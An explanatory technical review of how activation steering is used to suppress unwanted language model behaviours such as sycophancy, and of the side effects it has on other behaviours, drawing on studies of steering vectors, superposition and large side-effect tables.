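# Side effects of suppressing unwanted language model behaviour by steering away from an internal region

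## What it means to steer a model away from a region

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside the model while it runs. Developers use them, alongside older methods such as further training, to suppress unwanted behaviour, from help with dangerous requests to verbal habits like the goblin metaphors described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Steering against one behaviour may also change behaviours the developer did not set out to alter, and these changes are called side effects. For example, a model steered to flatter its users less might also become colder, or less willing to admit that it is unsure.

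Researchers disagree about how serious the side effects of steering are. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published work in *From Weights to Activations* and rated every type of steering as good on specificity, meaning that it changes the chosen behaviour with little effect on unrelated ones. A few months later, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored steered models on 67 behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* and concluded that steering rarely changes only the intended one. Understanding what steering does to a model helps explain how both views can find support.

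### Activations, layers and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The list ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used picture of how the layers pass information along. Each token has a running sum, called the residual stream. The sum begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer computes something from the sum and adds the result back. Some of these computations also use information from other tokens' streams. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a prediction of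 the next token.

Anything that steering adds to the residual stream at one layer stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Every later layer takes its input from this stream, including layers that have nothing to do with the behaviour being suppressed.

An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many properties of text, such as its sentiment or its language, correspond to directions in that space. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) defines this precisely for properties that are either present or absent. The definition uses each activation's projection on the direction, which is how far the activation extends along it, and sets two conditions. First, the projections must separate the texts that have the property from those that lack it. Second, changing only the projection must have the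 same effect on the output as changing the property in the input. The second condition is harder to meet, because a property can be readable from the activations without the model using it. Nobody has shown that the hypothesis holds for every concept. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work.

Directions also overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the standard simplified model, in which an activation *h* is a weighted sum of feature directions:

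h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here each *w* is a feature's direction and each *f* is the amount of that feature in the text. A space of *m* dimensions can have at most *m* directions at right angles to one another, so if a model represents more than *m* features, some of their directions must overlap. A reading along one of these directions picks up some of the features that overlap with it, and a push along it also shifts the readings for those features.

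### How to make a steering vector

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second activation from the first, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model wrote about how beautiful the other person was.

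One pair gives a noisy vector, as it carries every accidental difference between the two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Their recipe goes as follows:

1. Write multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour (sycophancy, for instance, which is telling users what they want to hear) and the other shows its opposite.
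2. Make two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the first answer and one with the letter of the second.
3. Run the model on both copies and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer.
4. Subtract the average activation of the second set from the average of the first.
5. While the model writes, add a multiple of this vector to the activation of every token after the user's prompt.

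In symbols, with *N* pairs and *α* for the steering coefficient, the number that sets how strong the push is:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(with behaviour) − h(without)]

h′ = h + αv

A positive coefficient strengthens the behaviour and a negative one is meant to weaken it. The team chose the layer by trying all of them. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the smaller of their two Llama 2 models and at layer 14 or 15 in the larger. They also limited the coefficient because large values made the text worse.

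The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as topic and grammar, but keeps any consistent difference between them. If the sycophantic answers in a dataset are also warmer, the "sycophancy" vector contains some warmth. The multiple-choice format keeps such differences small because the two copies differ by a single letter. More recent methods control these differences less tightly. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) asks a model 20 questions under five standing instructions that call for the behaviour and five that call for its opposite. With five replies to each combination, this gives 500 replies a side, and the vector is the difference between the two sides' averages over all the words in those replies. Such a vector is closer to how the model writes, but it can pick up more differences in length and tone.

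### Six ways to suppress a behaviour

Steering is one of several ways to suppress unwanted behaviour, and each changes a different part of the system. Training sets a model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterwards, while the model computes new activations for every text.

| Method | What the developer does | What it changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the vector | Applies the steering vector with a negative coefficient | Activations |
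| Ablate the direction | Removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction | Activations |
| Turn down a feature | Lowers one feature that a sparse autoencoder has found | Activations |
| Train against the outputs | Rewards replies without the behaviour, or trains on examples of better ones | Weights |
| Filter the training data | Deletes examples of the behaviour before training | Weights, through what the model learns |
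| Forbid the outputs | Adds a ban to the model's standing instructions | Input |

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers try to describe it. The method is attractive because nobody has to name the behaviour in advance, but the features may not match the model's own. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder can split one of the model's features into several, in which case turning down one of them leaves the rest in place.

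The division between weights and activations is less strict than it appears in the table. Layers write to the residual stream by addition, so a developer can also make ablation permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can write along a given direction. An instruction leaves the weights unchanged and works only through the activations it produces.

A developer can restore the original model by setting the steering coefficient to zero, just as they can by deleting an instruction, but training is hard to reverse. Ostermann and colleagues add that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people prefer, often changes behaviour broadly even when the aim is narrow.

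### Where "away" leads

A steering vector has a direction and a length, but where an activation ends up also depends on where it started. Suppose a model's activations have an average projection of 8 on some direction when it flatters the user and 5 when it does not, and nothing else differs. The steering vector then has length 3. Subtracting it once moves flattering replies from an average of 8 to 5, as intended, but it also moves ordinary replies from 5 to 2, a value the model may never produce by itself. Ablating the direction moves both to 0. A developer could instead set the projection to 5 everywhere, which would lower it for flattering replies and leave it roughly unchanged for ordinary ones.

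The example puts ordinary replies at 5 because real activations do not centre on zero. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, checked a range of open models and found that their activations are offset from zero in a consistent direction. Setting an activation to zero is therefore not neutral. The same problem arises when researchers remove whole components from models instead of directions. *Circuit Breaking*, a 2023 paper on removing behaviours in this way, warns that a value of zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal itself. The usual alternative is to substitute the average value over some set of texts, which deletes only the information that varies across those texts and keeps whatever is constant (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). However, in the image-recognition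 networks studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zero did significantly less damage than the average. It seems that researchers have to find the right value by testing the model at hand.

Subtracting a vector to steer a model away from one region also moves it toward another, and the choice of contrasting texts determines which one. Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of toxic comments and steered its continuations. They built one steering vector from loving texts and another from comments that were merely non-toxic. Both lowered toxicity, but the loving vector also made the text much more positive, while the non-toxic one had little effect on sentiment. A developer could describe using either vector as "steering away from toxicity", although their effects on sentiment differ.

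Panickssery and colleagues told a model that people should eat only dessert and asked for its opinion. With the sycophancy vector subtracted, the model said it understood the user's enthusiasm, then explained about sugar, calories and a balanced diet, rather than just answering "no". Penalising flattering replies during training likewise leaves open what the model will write instead.

So far this report has mostly discussed directions, but developers often speak of keeping a model out of a region. A latent region is a part of activation space where a model's activations fall when it produces a given kind of output. Unlike a direction, which extends indefinitely both ways, a region has a location and edges. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions within which a model's outputs stay very similar. It draws on earlier experiments with GPT-2, in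 which researchers moved gradually from one activation to another and saw the output change unevenly. If activation space is divided this way, a small push can leave the output almost unchanged, while a slightly larger one can move the model into a region that nobody has examined.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Ong and colleagues found that behaviour scores changed almost linearly with the steering coefficient, within the range that left the text intact. However, these scores are averages over many prompts, which can change smoothly even when individual replies change abruptly.

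### Three kinds of neighbour

Worries about side effects usually concern behaviours "close" to the steered one. "Close" has three meanings here, and a behaviour can be close in one sense but not in another.

Two behaviours can be close in meaning. For example, refusing to explain how to make a weapon and refusing to explain how to kill a process on a computer are both refusals of similarly worded requests.

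The directions for two behaviours can be close in activation space. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. If a developer subtracts a vector of length *L*, the projection on another behaviour's direction falls by *L* times the cosine between the two. The other behaviour may not change, because later layers may not use the shift or may transform it, and Ong and colleagues found cosine similarity to be a poor guide to side effects. *Behavioral Couplings* describes a direct test, which is to remove the part of the steering vector that lies along an untargeted behaviour's direction and then measure that behaviour again.

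Behaviours can also be close because similar situations bring them out. Sycophancy, reassurance and disagreement all come up when a user states an opinion, even though disagreement is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. An experiment can detect damage to a behaviour only if its prompts bring that behaviour out, so a model that has lost its ability to comfort people will look unharmed on a test of coding questions. For this reason, Ong and colleagues tried each vector on six sets of prompts, including coding tasks, angry customer complaints and borderline harmful requests.

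### Stating the question

The question of whether steering has side effects is too vague to settle, so a useful answer has to specify which other behaviours change, by how much, in which direction and compared with what.

Ong and colleagues offer a workable definition of the size and direction of a change in behaviour. They generate replies at five values of the steering coefficient and have a separate language model score every reply on each behaviour from 1 to 4. They then fit a straight line to the scores and multiply its slope by the width of the coefficient range to get the total change in the behaviour. The result is positive if steering amplified the behaviour and negative if steering suppressed it. The same calculation for the steered behaviour shows whether the intervention worked, which matters because a vector that does nothing will also have no side effects.

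Studies are most often weak in their choice of comparison. At a minimum, they should include a run of the same model with the steering coefficient set to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also has the model pick its most probable next token every time, so that any difference between the outputs must come from the steering. But a zero run cannot show whether a change is specific to the chosen direction or would follow from any disturbance to the model, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) adds random vectors of the same length. Studies that steer through training need an equivalent control, such as a copy of the model trained for the same amount on unrelated material.

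The same loss in performance can look small or large depending on the baseline. Panickssery and colleagues tested their steered model on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and judged that steering did not significantly affect its performance. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector, which was supposed to make the model invent fewer facts, lowered this to 0.57. The researchers had cut each question down to two options, so guessing would score 0.50, and the steered model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. The published table has no row for a random vector, so it doesn't show whether the hallucination direction caused the loss or any push of that size would have.

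## What the geometry of activations predicts

The simplest argument that steering has side effects uses only the angle between two directions. It is exact at the layer where a developer applies the vector, but experimental results differ on how well it predicts what the model writes.

### The cosine argument

Suppose *d* is the direction of the behaviour a developer wants to suppress, *f* is the direction of a neighbouring behaviour, and both have length 1. The reading along *f* is the projection of the activation *h* on it, or h·f for short. Subtracting *c* times *d* changes this reading to

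(h − cd)·f = h·f − c(d·f) = h·f − c cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The size of the fall, c cos θ, is the same for every text. With c = 4 and a cosine of 0.3, the reading along *d* falls by 4 and the reading along *f* by 1.2. If the cosine were −0.3, the neighbour's reading would rise by 1.2.

A change of 1.2 is large compared with the typical change along a random direction. Llama-3.1-8B, which several of the studies below use, has activations of 4,096 numbers. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of a direction's cosines with 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the average square is 1/4,096 and the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. At c = 4, the push typically moves the reading along a random direction by about 0.06, roughly a twentieth of the change along the neighbour.

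The same theorem shows that the squared shifts along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to c², which is 16 here, whichever *d* the developer chooses. The cosine weights all these directions equally, but later layers may use only some of them, so some measures of collateral damage give them different weights.

Ablation removes the whole projection on *d*, so *c* becomes h·d and the shift depends on the text:

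change along f = −(h·d) cos θ

In the earlier example, ablation would lower the neighbour's reading by 2.4 in the flattering replies, which had a projection of 8, and by 1.5 in the ordinary ones, which had a projection of 5. Ablation also weakens the neighbour's own signal. An activation made up only of *f*, at strength 1, has a projection of 0.3 on *d*, so ablation lowers its reading along *f* by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A loss of 9% may not matter, but at a cosine of 0.7 the loss would be about half. Subtraction doesn't weaken the signal this way, because it shifts all texts equally and so keeps the differences between them.

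### Superposition and unavoidable overlap

A model uses superposition when it represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in a plane. The features' directions are 120° apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If a text contains only the first feature, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A network can recover the feature exactly by treating negative readings as zero. But if all three features are equally present, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. Superposition therefore works as long as the features rarely occur together.

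Steering can disrupt this arrangement by making absent features appear present. Suppose a developer subtracts the first direction from the activations of a text that contains none of the three features. The readings become −1, 0.5 and 0.5, and setting negative readings to zero still leaves positive readings for two features the text doesn't contain. The same subtraction would correctly bring all three readings to zero if the text contained only the first feature, at strength 1.

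Three directions in a plane are crowded, but real models have far more room. For *n* directions in *m* dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of magnitude √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more (the Welch bound). With 4,096 dimensions and 40,960 feature directions, this is about 0.015, close to the typical cosine of a random pair. If a model scattered these directions at random, the largest cosine among the roughly 800 million pairs would still be only about 0.1. Trained models may not spread their features this evenly, but a cosine of 0.3 between two behaviours probably reflects something they have in common rather than a shortage of dimensions.

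The similarity between vectors for different traits often comes from the text used to make them. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in similar directions, and suggests that this is because descriptions of anxious people often mention lapses of attention. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plotted activations by warmth and sycophancy. The corner for warm but not sycophantic text was nearly empty, although the researchers had designed each example to show only one of the traits.

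Researchers have recently begun disputing how much superposition there is. Much of the original evidence came from neurons, the individual units inside a layer, because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He estimates that nearly 90% of neurons in one large model have a single main function, if one counts their positive and negative activity separately (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this definition of a single function is too loose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

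If these findings hold up, unrelated concepts are mixed by accident less often than many researchers believed. Steering could still have side effects on related behaviours. Cammarata explains the odd cases by proposing that a neuron starts out representing one concept and comes to represent related ones during training. Steering away from one concept would then also affect the related ones, which a developer is likely to care about.

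### Predicting side effects from a map of concepts

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (*Stories in Space*, 2026) tested whether the layout of related concepts predicts how far steering one of them shifts the others. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate the story so far on six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust), each from 0 to 10. They did the same with six genres and with six arbitrary concepts, including animals and magic.

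The researchers then drew a map for each group. They took the moments in the stories that scored highest on each concept and compressed the six ratings into a few dimensions, so that moments with similar ratings lie close together. A concept's place on the map is the average position of its top-scoring moments. Distances on the emotion map have a correlation of .93 with those in human data, where people rated emotion words by how pleasant and how intense they were. A second map, made from activations instead of ratings, had nearly the same layout.

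Finally, they steered the model towards each concept in turn and recorded the change in all six ratings. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Distance on the map correlated with the steering effect at .65 across pairs of emotions, accounting for about 42% of the variation, and at .42 across pairs of genres, accounting for about 18%. The map did not predict the effects among the arbitrary concepts, even though steering towards one of these changed the ratings for the others more than it did among emotions or genres.

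These correlations may overstate how well the map predicts side effects, because they probably include each concept's effect on itself, at a distance of zero. Six concepts give 36 combinations of steered and measured concept, and in six of these the two are the same. The p-value published for genres is .01, which is what a standard two-sided test gives for all 36 combinations. Leaving out the six would give .02.

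The researchers also sorted the concepts into clusters. Happiness and surprise form one cluster of emotions, and the other four emotions form the second. Steering towards an emotion affected others in its cluster, but the average effect on the opposite cluster disappeared. Individual emotions in the opposite cluster could still change, as when steering towards sadness lowered happiness, because a rise in one concept can cancel out a fall in another in the average.

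The experiment also shows that a shift at one layer can fail to reach the output. The team made some steering vectors from probes, which are formulas trained to predict the ratings from the activations, and others by subtracting averages. When they added a probe vector at a single layer, later layers cancelled it within a few steps and the ratings stayed the same. Changing the ratings with probe vectors required adding them at seven layers at once. Vectors made by subtracting averages worked at a single layer and disturbed the other concepts less, but their largest effect on the target was also smaller, so some of their apparent precision may just be weaker steering.

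All of these results concern how a model rates a story somebody else wrote. A model that rates a story as angrier will not necessarily write angrier replies.

### Removing the overlap

If overlapping directions cause side effects, making the directions perpendicular should prevent those effects. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* with vectors for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model of similar size up and down on each trait, asked the steered models interview questions, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. They repeated the experiment with five adjusted sets of vectors. The strictest adjustment brought the cosine between every pair of vectors below 0.00000001.

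The table gives the results for Llama with the original vectors and with the strictly perpendicular ones. Each number is the score after steering up minus the score after steering down, so the largest possible value is 4.

| Steered trait | Its own change, original | Largest change in another trait, original | Its own change, perpendicular | Largest change in another trait, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
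| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Before the adjustment, the largest side effect was about as big as the intended effect. Afterwards, its average size fell by only 7%, from 3.1 to 2.9. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that perpendicular vectors do not make traits independent in the model's behaviour. The Mistral model showed the same pattern for four of the traits. Its neuroticism score barely changed with the neuroticism vector in any version, though other traits still moved by about a point.

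The result is less damaging to the cosine argument than it looks, because each of the new perpendicular vectors can still overlap with the original directions of the others. For example, two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are about 73° apart. The strict method turns each of them about 9° away from the other to make them perpendicular. The new first direction is then only 81° from the old second direction, which gives a cosine of 0.15. If the model uses the old second direction, half of the predicted side effect remains.

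However, the measured side effects fell by much less than half, so the angles must not be the only cause. Later layers could turn a push on openness into friendliness, whatever the angles at the steered layer. The judge might also score a friendly answer as calmer and more open than it is. Or the steering may have been too strong for the scale. With most scores already near 3 out of 4, a much weaker push could have produced almost the same scores.

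Removing the overlap also made the steered answers less fluent. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 after steering up, and from 3.8 to 2.8 after steering down. The baseline scores come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). That paper found that strict orthogonality made steering substantially weaker, and argued that the traits share structure the model needs for coherent text. One of the milder-sounding adjustments, which corrects the vectors one after another, reversed two of Llama's five vectors, so that steering "up" on conscientiousness lowered it by 3 points.

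Perpendicular vectors seem to help when a developer applies several at once. If two vectors share a component, adding both applies that component twice, and orthogonalising them removes the duplication. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trained its vectors in sequence to reduce their correlations and kept the text coherent at high steering strengths. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* also recommends orthogonalising before combining traits, but acknowledges that some interference remains. A developer who suppresses one behaviour with a single vector has no such duplication to remove.

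Comparing vectors by their angles is also unreliable because many different vectors steer equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. The difference in behaviour was negligible, averaging about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Yet adding a perpendicular vector of equal length lowers a vector's cosine with a typical neighbour by about 30%. Two developers could therefore report quite different cosines for vectors that have the same effect.

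### One vector, four tasks

The experiments so far mostly use vectors that push a behaviour harder as the coefficient grows. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, however, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model to a different task at each of four coefficients, and to that task alone. One of the four tasks is writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer for a different task, and found that their sum steers for an unrelated third task.

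The equation for the neighbour's reading still holds in these cases, since it follows from the definition of a projection, but the inference from readings to behaviour fails. Doubling *c* doubles the shift along every direction, so the neighbour that moves most at a low coefficient also moves most at a high one. A threshold for each behaviour could explain why a second task appears once the push is large enough, but not why the first task stops, as it does in Hewitt's experiment. The linear account also wrongly predicts that the sum of two vectors will produce a mixture of the two original tasks.

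Someone suppressing a behaviour can therefore infer little for certain about a vector's effects at one coefficient from a test at another. A vector that looks harmless at half strength could have a different effect at full strength, not just twice the effect. Two vectors that each pass a test alone could fail it when applied together.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting thousands of numbers little by little until the vector did what he wanted. One objection is that a search this powerful may find directions that the model never uses on its own. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely, and allows that a good definition may exist. His experiments prove that strange vectors exist, but not how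 often a developer would come across one by accident.

Evidence from ordinary vectors supports the linear picture more strongly. In *PERSONA*, trait scores rose steadily as positive coefficients increased, and negative coefficients suppressed the traits. This agrees with the nearly straight lines that Ong and colleagues found. The probes in *Stories in Space* predicted the model's ratings with a typical error of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, using activations recorded before anyone had asked about emotions. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors and reading activations with linear probes both work well, and that some directions may be truly linear, but he objects to assuming linearity without checking.

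Even ordinary steering vectors have less regular effects on single replies than on averages over many replies. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the observation that the same vector for the same concept can work on one text and fail on another.

### Choosing what to measure

Geometry is most useful for deciding which behaviours to test. Before generating any replies, a developer can compute how far steering shifts activations along any known direction, and a large shift is a reason to look more closely. Small shifts are weaker evidence that there are no side effects, because later layers can amplify them and the list of known directions is incomplete. Features from sparse autoencoders are unlikely to complete that list. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts down into such features, and the feature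 matching the concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases.

Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly, while *Stories in Space* predicted steering effects from a map of concepts. These results need not conflict, because the two studies used different kinds of distance. The map was built from the model's own ratings of stories, so it was already a record of behaviour. It also covered small groups of related concepts and failed on the arbitrary group, whereas Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours of many kinds.

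A developer can draw such a map with little compute, since it requires only the unsteered model, and can start testing with the behaviours closest to the one they want to suppress. The tests still require steered replies, generated with the coefficient and combination of vectors the developer intends to use.

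## Steering one behaviour and measuring many others

Researchers can steer one behaviour and measure as many others as possible, rather than guess which neighbouring behaviours are at risk. Ong and colleagues steered 67 behaviours in turn and scored the replies on all 67. This gives a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

### Building the table

The behaviours come from seven kinds of work: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, support, creative writing and safety. They include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. The researchers tested three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose names give their sizes in billions of weights.

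They built each vector from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and scaled it to length 1. They then added a multiple of it to one middle layer's activations at every token of the prompt and reply.

Each of the six prompt sets contributed 16 prompts, for a total of 96. The model wrote four replies to every prompt at each of five steering coefficients, which gave 1,920 replies per vector and about 128,000 per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, judged the replies. Each score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a 60% probability of a 2 and a 40% probability of a 3 give a score of 2.4.

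The researchers fitted a separate straight line to the 20 scores for each prompt. Its slope is

β = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where α is the steering coefficient, ᾱ is the average coefficient and *s* is the score. The table entry *M* is the average slope over the 96 prompts, and the total change is Δ = wM, where *w* is the width of the coefficient range.

The researchers chose the widest range of steering strengths that left the text intact, meaning that the replies were at most 20% harder for the unsteered model to predict and did not become too repetitive. The published changes therefore show the effects of nearly the strongest usable steering, and weaker steering should have smaller side effects.

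Some vectors did not reliably change the behaviour they were meant to steer. Ong and colleagues excluded these vectors, leaving 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen, but still measured the corresponding behaviours.

Testing 52 vectors against 66 other behaviours gives 3,432 possible side effects. At the usual 5% threshold, about 170 of these would look significant even if the vectors did nothing. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than 5% of the effects that pass.

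### Many side effects, most of them small

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible side effects tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Average per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Steering one behaviour typically changed a third to a half of the others. The median change was 7% or 8% of the possible range, which is three points on the scale from 1 to 4. For each steered behaviour, multiplying the rows gives one or two side effects larger than half a point in Gemma-3-4B and about seven in each of the other models.

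Given these numbers, a study that checks a few unrelated behaviours for large changes could easily find none, especially in the smallest model. This helps explain why Ostermann and colleagues could rate steering as good on specificity.

The effects also varied widely around the average. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative (making unrequested suggestions) changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9. The largest single effect came from steering the model to explain its policies more clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

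Noise can't explain most of these effects. Ong and colleagues rebuilt the table twice, using a different half of the prompts each time. The two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and at least 99% of the 100 largest effects kept their sign. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, although this check covered just six cases.

The table is much less informative about when a side effect appears. In Gemma-3-4B, the researchers subtracted each pair's average effect and compared what remained across the six prompt sets. These differences barely reproduced, with a correlation of 0.28. Finding out whether a side effect is worse for angry customers than for programmers would require many more prompts of each kind.

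It is also unclear whether steering is more specific in the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, which may have had fewer side effects because it received weaker pushes. The researchers set the coefficients relative to the typical length of an activation, and the strongest push that left the text intact was 1% to 6% of that length in Gemma-3-4B, compared with 30% to 80% in Qwen.

### Elaborate replies and terse ones

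Most of the variation in the table follows one pattern. If each steered behaviour is given one number, each measured behaviour is given another, and the predicted side effect is their product, the best choice of numbers reproduces about 64% of the variation in all three models. Initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation from its prerequisites are at one end of the pattern, and minimal answers and punchy copy are at the other. Vectors for the elaborate behaviours tend to strengthen the other elaborate behaviours and weaken the terse ones.

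Ong and colleagues tested whether the pattern arises simply because the judge gives longer replies higher scores. The pattern remained just as strong after they removed the usual effect of length from the scores, and it was nearly absent from ordinary replies, where the largest shared pattern explained only about 10% of the variation. However, a vector's place in the pattern correlated at about 0.93 with how much the vector lengthened replies. Vectors that lengthen replies seem to add real examples and explanations, which then affect the judge's scores.

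A developer who steers a model against a talkative habit should expect barer replies in general. In the Gemma models, this main pattern has little to do with refusal or detecting harmful intent. In Qwen, it is closely connected to refusal, so making the model terser might also change which requests it refuses. About half of the significant side effects come more from other, less regular patterns.

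The same trade-off appears when developers use instructions instead of vectors. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, collected 12 common style words from 127 papers on conversational agents. They told GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to adopt one style at a time, such as concise, expert or friendly. Qwen3-8B then compared each styled reply with a plain one and picked whichever showed a given style more strongly. If the styled replies win 50% of the time, the instruction made no difference to that style.

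Replies from models told to be concise won 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. These figures reflect a judge's impressions, and a concise reply may be just as accurate as a long one. Still, users may form similar impressions.

Cho and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by keeping the instruction to be concise and adding a steering vector for expertise to Llama's activations. The win rate rose from 28% to 66% for expertise but fell from 81% to 37% for concision. Asking for both styles in the instruction gave 71% for expertise and 48% for concision. Asking for expertise alone also gave 48% for concision, so the word "concise" apparently had no effect when the instruction also asked for expertise.

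Some styles go together better. Qwen3-8B had been less efficient when told to be polite. Adding an efficiency vector raised its win rate for politeness from 70% to 96%, but raised its win rate for efficiency only from 44% to 46%.

### Why similarity gives the wrong sign

Steering towards one behaviour can strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakens the first. Ong and colleagues found such opposite effects in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly changed the other. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps thorough answers tend to include caveats, whereas answers that focus on uncertainty cover less of the subject.

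A stricter test confirmed nearly all of these pairs: 39 of 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen. Cho and colleagues found similar reversals with instructions. Telling a model to be expert raised its win rate for efficiency to 66.0%, while telling it to be efficient lowered its win rate for expertise to 34.6% or 37.8% (they report both figures).

The cosine similarity between A and B is the same as between B and A, so any forecast based on it alone must be the same whether we steer A and measure B or steer B and measure A. When the two true effects have opposite signs, at least one forecast has the wrong sign.

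This limitation explains only part of cosine's poor record, because most mutual pairs agree in sign. Ong and colleagues split the table into a part that is the same in both directions and a part that reverses sign. The first part makes up 59% to 65% of the total squared size, so a perfect symmetric measure could explain roughly that much. Raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variation among behaviours held out of the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions reached 23%. The best version differed between models, so a developer would need to measure the side effects before choosing one.

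Researchers often check a new vector's cosine with the model's refusal direction and take a low value as a sign that the vector will have little effect on refusal. Across the three models, the correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusal was between −0.10 and −0.02. The data are too limited to show that the true correlation is zero, but they rule out the moderate positive correlation that this check would need to be useful.

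### Forecasting side effects without steering

Because comparing two steering vectors works badly, Ong and colleagues designed a forecast that treats the steered and measured behaviours differently. They fitted both components to between 1,288 and 2,039 replies from each unsteered model.

One component is a linear probe for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the activation at a later layer. The other is a propagation map, a matrix *W* that estimates the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steering layer, four or five layers earlier. If *v* is the steering vector for behaviour *i*, then *Wv* estimates what the push has become by the time it reaches the probes. The forecast for behaviour *j* is the product of this estimate with the weights *r* of its probe:

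predicted side effect = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

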